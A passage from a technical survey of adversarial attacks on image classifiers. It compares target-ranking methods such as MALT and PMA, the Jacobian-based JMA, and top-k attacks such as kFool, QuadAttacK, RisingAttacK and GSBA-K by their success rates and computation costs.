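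Multiplying all the logits by a constant, which is one form of masking, does not affect MALT because it changes neither the linearised distances nor the DLR loss. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace many failures of the cross-entropy loss to rounding errors, which depend on the gap between the two highest logits. They address this by rescaling the logits by this gap before computing the loss. Neither approach helps if the network contains a step with no useful gradient.

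Omitting Square Attack did not weaken the attack on any of the nine networks that Melamed and colleagues tested. However, these were among the strongest networks on RobustBench, and gradient attacks work well on them, so the results do not show that the omission is safe for a new defence. Even the full AutoAttack can overestimate the accuracy of a defence that masks its gradients. It left k-winners-take-all with 19% accuracy, but an attack designed for that defence reduced the accuracy to zero.

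*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes the opposite choice, leaving out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and keeping Square Attack. This saves fewer passes than leaving out Square Attack would, since Square Attack takes nearly twice as many passes as targeted FAB for each surviving image.

A compromise is to check for gradient masking before relying on MALT. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for robustness tests, screens each model for masking. One of its checks compares a gradient-based attack with one that uses no gradients and flags the model if their results differ by more than 0.15. If that figure is a difference in success rates, it equals 15 percentage points, which is far more lenient than AutoAttack's warning threshold of 0.2 percentage points.

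An evaluator could also run Square Attack on a sample of the images that survive MALT. For 200 images this takes a million passes, or 17 minutes at 1,000 passes per second, compared with over four hours for all 2,992 surviving images on Swin-L. This sample would reveal serious masking but could miss a problem that affects only a few images in a thousand.

### A better loss instead of a better ranking

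Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, improved on AutoAttack by about as much as MALT did without changing how it ranks the classes. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) is untargeted. It increases the difference between the highest wrong class's probability and the correct class's probability. The gradient of this loss is

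p_max · (row max) − p_y · (row y) + (p_y − p_max) · (the sum over all classes i of p_i · (row i))

where y is the correct class and max is the wrong class with the highest probability. This weighted sum of rows takes one backward pass. Within APGD, the new loss lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 1.22 points compared with the best of three older losses. The improvement was smaller on the datasets with fewer classes.

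On ImageNet, PMA alone was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy 0.08 to 0.34 points higher, but it took about 3% of the time. Xie and colleagues then combined PMA with targeted APGD towards nine classes to make PMA+. On all 29 networks they tested, PMA+ left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.03 to 0.09 points on ImageNet and 0.02 to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, in a quarter of the time.

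PMA+ and MALT need nearly the same amount of computation. Both run targeted APGD nine times. MALT adds 100 passes to choose the targets, and PMA+ adds an untargeted run of about 200 passes. Their ImageNet results are not directly comparable, because the unattacked accuracies differ for some of the same networks. On CIFAR-100, however, four networks appear in both papers, judging by their architectures and unattacked accuracies.

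| Network | AutoAttack, Melamed and colleagues | AutoAttack, Xie and colleagues | MALT | PMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.68% | 42.66% | 42.63% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.18% | 39.20% | 39.18% | 39.17% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 38.79% | 38.77% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | 36.88% | 36.89% | 36.81% | 36.85% |

PMA+ is stronger on three of the networks, by one to three images out of 10,000, and MALT is stronger on the fourth by four images. The two AutoAttack columns differ by up to four images, and on one network Xie and colleagues' AutoAttack figure equals MALT's. Most of MALT's gains on CIFAR-100 are therefore no larger than the variation between the two sets of AutoAttack results. Only the gain of seven images on the last network clearly exceeds it.

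The two ideas can be combined. Running PMA first and then APGD towards MALT's nine targets would take about 2,100 passes for each surviving image. If the two methods succeed on different images, the combination would be stronger than either alone.

### How much any ranking could gain

A better ranking can improve only on what the logit ranking misses. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) measured this on CIFAR-100 by comparing short lists of targets with all 99 wrong classes. It ranked the classes by probability, which gives the same order as ranking them by logit.

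Attacking only the three highest-ranked targets kept 99.49% of the full attack's strength in 3.1% of the time, and attacking the top five kept 99.82% in 5.1% of the time. If strength means the number of successful attacks, and the full attack succeeded on about 76.5% of images, as a similar attack in the same work did, then using five targets lowered the success rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Using nine would presumably lower it less. MALT's gains of 0 to 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this, though the networks are different. ImageNet has ten times as many classes, so the logit ranking may miss more successful attacks there.

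The same work also tested ranking the classes at an adversarial example instead of the original image. The improvements were limited, so it kept the ranking at the original image, which takes no extra computation.

Its comparison of losses may matter for MALT too. In a 20-step targeted attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the plain difference between the target's and the correct class's logits succeeded on 5,219 images and the targeted DLR loss on 5,078. The DLR loss succeeded on only two images where the plain difference failed. As the previous section explained, the DLR loss can weight the classes badly when the target ranks far down the list, and MALT is designed to include such targets. However, Xie and colleagues found differences of at most 0.05 points between the two losses when they combined PMA with 100-step targeted APGD on CIFAR-10. Testing MALT with the plain difference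 on ImageNet would show whether the DLR loss limits its gains there.

### Choosing a target during the attack

Two papers from 2026 address a related weakness of untargeted attacks, which can lower the correct class's probability without raising any one wrong class enough to overtake it. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class 20%, so the attack fails. In the second, the correct class has 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack succeeds, even though the cross-entropy loss is lower than in the first.

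Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization, first lowers the correct class's probability. Later stages reduce the probabilities of other classes to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class. They report that the attack is stronger than earlier ones for the computation it uses. Like PMA, it takes one backward pass per step and needs no list of target classes.

Attacks that have access only to the classifier's scores cannot compute the gradients that MALT's ranking requires. For these attacks, *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) runs an untargeted attack for a few steps and then targets the wrong class with the highest probability. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of SimBA, an attack that tries small changes one at a time, from 43% to 70%. With Square Attack on a cross-entropy loss, success rose from 81% to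 94%.

With a random target, success fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, well below the untargeted results. Targeting the highest-scoring wrong class at the original image worked almost as well as choosing the target during the attack. SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with the first method and 80% with the second, and Square Attack succeeded 96% of the time with both. On ordinary networks, then, the logit ranking usually provides a target that works, even if that target is not the nearest class.

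On two adversarially trained networks, Tariolle and Yger found no significant difference between untargeted attacks and attacks with either kind of target. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or used all its iterations without succeeding, so a better target could have helped with only a few. MALT's gains also come from robust networks, but they amount to at most three images in 5,000 on ImageNet, which a test on 50 images per network could not have detected.

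## Attacks that must beat many classes at once: JMA and top-k attacks

AutoAttack and MALT aim at one target class at a time but accept any wrong label that results. An attacker may have a stricter goal, such as producing one particular label or removing the true class from the five suggestions that an image search returns. These goals require getting several logits into the right order at once, so the attack needs information about more than one competing class.

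### Why one competing class is sometimes not enough

An attack can change a linear classifier's label by crossing just one face of the polyhedron around the input, but to get a chosen label t, it has to enter the polyhedron where t's logit is above all K − 1 others.

Suppose the three-class example from the first section has a fourth class, D, with a logit of 8 and the row (0.0, 1.2). The shortest step that brings C level with A is still (−0.8, 0.6), but this step also raises D to 8.72, above C's 8.32. The step is therefore enough for an untargeted attack but not for one that targets C. The shortest step that reaches C is (−0.5, 1.0), which has length 1.12 and leaves A, C and D level at 9.2.

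Pushing the true class out of the top k predictions also requires crossing more than one class boundary. In the original three-class example, removing A from the top two requires both B and C to overtake it. The shortest step that does this is (−2.0, −1.0), with length 2.24, whereas a step of length 1 is enough to change the label.

The table lists the conditions for each goal on ImageNet-1K, with k = 5.

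| Goal | Condition | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | One class beats the current class | 1, for any of 999 classes |
| Label t | t beats every other class | 999 |
| Five chosen classes on top, in a chosen order | Each beats the next, and the fifth beats all the rest | 999 |
| Five chosen classes on top, in any order | Each beats every class outside the set | 4,975 |
| True class outside the top five | Five classes beat the true class | 5, for any of 8.2 trillion sets |

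The last goal has few conditions, but the attack has to choose which five classes to raise, and it cannot try every set.

### How JMA works

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, propose a targeted attack that takes every competing class into account. Write g_j for class j's logit minus the target's, and w_j for the gradient of that difference. At the current image, the attack solves the linearised problem

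minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to g_j + w_j·δ ≤ 0 for every class j other than t

To derive the solution, Tondi and colleagues first find the shortest change to the image that produces a given change Δ in the outputs. Its squared length is Δᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δ, where J is the Jacobian. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which is larger in directions where the outputs are harder to move. They then choose the Δ that reaches the target's region with the smallest such distance. JMA stands for Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance Attack.

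Solving for δ directly would involve 150,528 unknowns for an ImageNet image. The attack instead solves the dual problem, which has one unknown λ_j per competing class:

minimise ½ ‖Σ λ_j w_j‖₂² − Σ λ_j g_j subject to λ_j ≥ 0

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, and its solution gives the step δ = −Σ λ_j w_j. A class gets a positive λ_j only if it ties with the target after the step and so limits how short the step can be. In the four-class example with target C, λ is about 0.21 for A, 0.63 for D and 0 for B, so B has no influence on the step.

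If the full step gives the image the target label, JMA shortens the step by binary search and stops. Otherwise, it moves the image only a small distance ε in the same direction, computes the full Jacobian again and solves the new problem. Every iteration therefore takes at least one backward pass per output.

Tondi and colleagues call the results nearly optimal, a description that applies to the linearised problem. After the first step, JMA, like DeepFool, minimises the distance from the current image rather than from the original. It also does not account for the permitted pixel range until it clips the result.

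### Output codes and multi-label classifiers

JMA's main purpose is to attack classifiers that do not have one output per class. Some networks use error-correcting output codes, which give each class a string of +1s and −1s. The network outputs one number per position in the string and picks the class whose string best matches those numbers. The Jacobian has one row per position, but the target class still has to beat K − 1 other classes.

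A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each of n labels applies to an image, so it has 2ⁿ possible answers. This gives about a million combinations for the 20 labels of the VOC2012 dataset and about 10²⁴ for the 80 labels of MS-COCO. Treating each combination as a competing class would make the problem too large to solve.

Tondi and colleagues reduce the 2ⁿ − 1 constraints to n without changing the solution. The constraint for changing several labels is the sum of the constraints for changing each one, so the target combination beats all others exactly when each output is on the right side of its own threshold.

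### JMA's results

The tests used 200 images per task and a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. JMA's results vary with ε, and the table gives one setting per task. The rival is the other attack with the highest success rate.

| Task | JMA: success | JMA: time per image | Rival: success | Rival: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one output per class | 98% | 2.5 s | 82% | 1,885 s |
| Traffic signs, output codes | 98% | 9.4 s | 93% | 2,313 s |
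| CIFAR-10, output codes | 100% | 1.9 s | 100% | 8.6 s |
| MNIST, output codes | 100% | 46 s | 78% | 600 s |
| VOC2012, change 5 of 20 labels | 95% | 79 s | 90% | 420 s |
| VOC2012, change 10 of 20 labels | 88% | 278 s | 72% | 2,184 s |
| VOC2012, change all 20 labels | 26% | 1,677 s | 0% | – |
| MS-COCO, change 10 of 80 labels | 100% | 40 s | 0% | – |
| NUS-WIDE, change 10 of 81 labels | 100% | 20 s | 0% | – |

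The number of labels to change seems to affect an attack's difficulty more than the number of constraints does. JMA changed 10 of 80 labels on MS-COCO more easily than all 20 on VOC2012, although MS-COCO has four times as many constraints. Most of the 70 labels that must stay the same on MS-COCO probably never come near their thresholds.

With one output per class, JMA was fast but did not find the smallest changes. At settings where JMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack each succeeded on just over 80% of the traffic signs, JMA's mean squared change was twice as large, so its l2 norm was about 40% larger. The two attacks may have succeeded on different images, but the result still casts doubt on whether JMA is "nearly optimal" for ordinary classifiers.

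Tondi and colleagues tested JMA on a Vision Transformer they trained on the 2,000 largest classes of ImageNet-21K. The model labelled 66% of unaltered images correctly. JMA was not tested on ImageNet-1K, which has half as many classes. The l2 norms below are converted from the reported mean squared changes, for 224 by 224 images. The conversion assumes the changes were squared, although the printed formula omits the squares, because without them the average change would be about a thousandth of one brightness level.

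| ε | Success | l2 norm | Jacobians per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.76 | 21.6 | 446 s |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.97 | 14.2 | 297 s |
| 0.6 | 100% | 1.8 | 8.6 | 179 s |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 | 7.1 | 160 s |

The reported iterations include six binary-search steps, which the count of Jacobians leaves out. The attack takes 21 or 22 seconds per Jacobian at every setting, and attacking 1,000 images would take two to five days. Tondi and colleagues attribute the long times to the least-squares problem, but each iteration also needs 2,000 backward passes, and they do not time the two parts separately. They ran no other attack on this task, so it is unclear how much the full set of constraints helps when K is large.

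### Adding constraints only when a class violates them

JMA computes a gradient for every class, although most classes probably have a λ_j of zero. An attack could get the same step from far fewer gradients. The following method is derived from the linearised problem, and none of the attacks in this section uses it.

1. Start with only the current class as a constraint, which takes one backward pass.
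2. Solve the small dual problem to get a step δ.
3. Compute J·δ with one forward-mode pass, which gives the predicted change in all K logits.
4. If any class is still predicted to beat the target, add the worst offenders as constraints, with one backward pass each, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the target is predicted to beat every class.

The final step is the same as JMA's. Leaving out constraints cannot make the shortest step longer, so if the solution of the smaller problem satisfies all K − 1 constraints, no shorter step satisfies them.

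In the four-class example, the first solution is (−0.8, 0.6), and the check shows D ahead of C. Adding D changes the solution to (−0.5, 1.0), which leaves B at 7.95, below C's 9.2. The attack finds the correct step without computing B's gradient.

If five rounds add 20 classes in total, one iteration takes about 25 passes instead of 2,000. The reduction would be smaller if many classes resembled the target. For example, a step that turns a car into one breed of dog may also raise the scores of a hundred other breeds. In the worst case, the method computes every gradient.

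An ordinary forward pass at the changed image could replace the third step. It gives the network's true logits, so if the target comes first, the attack has succeeded. But if another class beats the target only because the network is not linear, the solution to the small problem may already satisfy that class's linear constraint. Adding the constraint would then change nothing, and the attack would have to compute new gradients at the changed image.

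An untargeted attack such as DeepFool can't use this kind of check, because it can still succeed when its shortlist omits the nearest class. With a fixed target, an omitted class that matters is detected as soon as it scores higher than the target. Omitting such classes also makes a targeted step too short, but makes DeepFool's step too long.

An attack can also solve the full problem without a shortlist, because the dual problem depends only on dot products between gradient differences. These dot products can be computed from the Gram matrix described in the section on time and memory, and computing that matrix takes one backward pass per feature.

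### Pushing the true class out of the top k

*DeepFool* moves an image only just across the nearest boundary, so the true class usually drops to second place. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) extends DeepFool to kFool, which pushes the true class out of the top k predictions.

At each iteration, kFool takes the k wrong classes with the highest logits and computes the direction towards each one's linearised boundary. It scales these directions to length one and moves the image along their sum. The length of the step depends on the sum of the distances to the k boundaries. Because kFool selects classes by logit, it can miss a closer class further down the ranking, although Tursynbek and colleagues describe the k boundaries as the nearest. Each iteration needs k + 1 gradients, or six for k = 5, regardless of the number of classes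 K.

Adding up the directions is simpler than solving for a step that crosses every boundary, but less accurate. In the three-class example with k = 2, kFool's step is (−2.1, −0.3), which takes the image 0.5 past the boundary with C but leaves it 0.5 short of the boundary with B, so A is still in second place. If the attack recomputes the signed distances, they add up to zero, so the next step has length zero and the attack gets stuck if the classifier is linear. Solving the small dual problem gives the correct step, (−2.0, −1.0), from the same gradients.

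Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, and kFool rarely failed in the experiments. On an ImageNet ResNet-18 with k = 5, it removed the true class from the top five for 99.8% of images and took 0.68 seconds per image. A top-k version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 99.9% and took 33.3 seconds per image, but its changes to the images were half as large. kFool's changes may be larger because of how it combines the directions, which classes it chooses, or how few iterations it runs.

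### Putting chosen classes in a chosen order

Zhang and Wu introduced ordered top-k attacks in 2020, along with a method called adversarial distillation. The attacker constructs a probability distribution with the k chosen classes at the top in the right order, then changes the image to bring the network's probabilities closer to that distribution. All K classes enter the loss, but the loss is a single number, so each step takes one backward pass whatever the values of k and K.

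Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, criticise this loss as too restrictive because the designed distribution also fixes the probabilities of the classes outside the top k, although their order does not matter. The top-k version of Carlini and Wagner's loss compares the highest logit outside the chosen classes with the lowest among them, but it can disturb an order that is already correct.

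The QuadAttacK attack keeps the K − 1 ordering constraints and applies them to the features, the inputs of the last layer. Since the logits are linear in the features, a quadratic programming solver can find the nearest features that satisfy all the constraints. One backward pass then gives a direction for changing the image that moves its features closer to that solution. QuadAttacK therefore considers every class without computing the Jacobian with respect to the image.

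The table shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target classes. The nine runs each use a different weight for the trade-off between success and the size of the change.

| k | Budget | Top-k Carlini–Wagner | Adversarial distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 steps | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 9 runs of 30 steps | 42.2% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 9 runs of 60 steps | 0% | 20.2% | 99.9% |
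| 15 | 60 steps | 0% | 0% | 94.0% |
| 20 | 60 steps | 0% | 0% | 25.5% |

Adversarial distillation reaches its limit at about k = 10. It did even worse on two transformers, with success rates of 6.9% and 11.2% for k = 10 and the same budget. As k grows, the goal becomes harder to reach, although each step takes no more computation.

The solver slows down QuadAttacK, which completed 2.5 steps per second on the ResNet-50, compared with 32 for adversarial distillation. The solver handles K − 1 constraints for any k, so its work grows with the number of classes. Adding constraints only when a class violates them would take especially little computation here, because checking all the classes requires one multiplication by the last layer's weights, about two million operations, and no pass through the network.

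Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) introduce RisingAttacK in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. The attack works on the image itself and linearises the network as JMA does, but they consider K − 1 constraints impractical at ImageNet's scale. They condense the logits to k + M + 1 values, where M is usually five times k and a smooth term replaces a maximum over classes. For k = 20, this gives a Jacobian with 121 rows instead of 1,000, although their example has 101, which would fit M = 4k. The number of rows therefore depends on the number of chosen classes and not on K.

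As printed, the derivation simplifies the problem by multiplying both sides of a set of inequalities by a matrix that can have negative entries. This is an error because multiplying by such a matrix does not preserve the inequalities. Leaving the matrix on the left-hand side would avoid the error without adding any unknowns.

RisingAttacK nevertheless worked well in the experiments. With 60 steps on a ResNet-50 and k = 20, it and QuadAttacK both succeeded about 83% of the time, but RisingAttacK's changes had an l2 norm of 3.7, compared with 10.1 for QuadAttacK's. (The l1 and l2 columns in the results are evidently swapped, since an l1 norm is never smaller than the l2 norm.) QuadAttacK's success rate is much higher in these experiments than in 2023, perhaps because the pretrained networks came from a different library. For k = 30, RisingAttacK succeeded on 66% of images and QuadAttacK on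 21%.

The extra rows make RisingAttacK slower as k grows. It took 0.6 seconds per image for k = 1, 3.4 for k = 10, 6.7 for k = 20 and 17.0 for k = 30, while QuadAttacK took between 3.4 and 5.3 seconds across these values of k.

### Top-k attacks without gradients

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers that return only their probabilities. It adds random noise to the image, measures how the probabilities change and combines the noise patterns into an estimate of the best direction. It first uses this estimate to find a point on the boundary of the goal region, then moves along the boundary to reduce the size of the change to the image.

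A targeted attack must fill the top k places with a given set of k classes, in any order. The estimate uses the probabilities of those classes and gives more weight to noise that raises several of them together. The attack uses the other classes only to check whether it has succeeded.

For an untargeted attack, the estimate needs only two classes at a time. The true class is outside the top k exactly when the k-th most probable wrong class has a higher probability than it does, so the attack tries to increase the difference between these two probabilities. An attack with access to gradients could try to increase the difference between the two classes' logits instead, with one backward pass per step for any k and K, though the class in k-th place may change during the attack.

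Each query returns all K probabilities, so neither k nor K affects the number of queries per estimate. But attacks succeed less often as k grows. The table gives results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 30,000 queries, with l2 limits of 4 for targeted and 2 for untargeted attacks. Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack to top-k goals for comparison.

| k | GSBA-K, targeted | Square Attack, targeted | GSBA-K, untargeted | Square Attack, untargeted |
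|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 70.4% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 87.6% | 44.8% | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 27.0% | 93.9% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 16.6% | 92.6% | 66.8% |

The targeted results are not comparable with those for ordered attacks, even apart from the lack of gradients. Reza and colleagues took each set of target classes from the top k predictions for another real image, so the classes often resemble each other and their scores tend to rise together. The ordered attacks had to place random classes, such as a submarine, a wig and a macaw, in a specified order.
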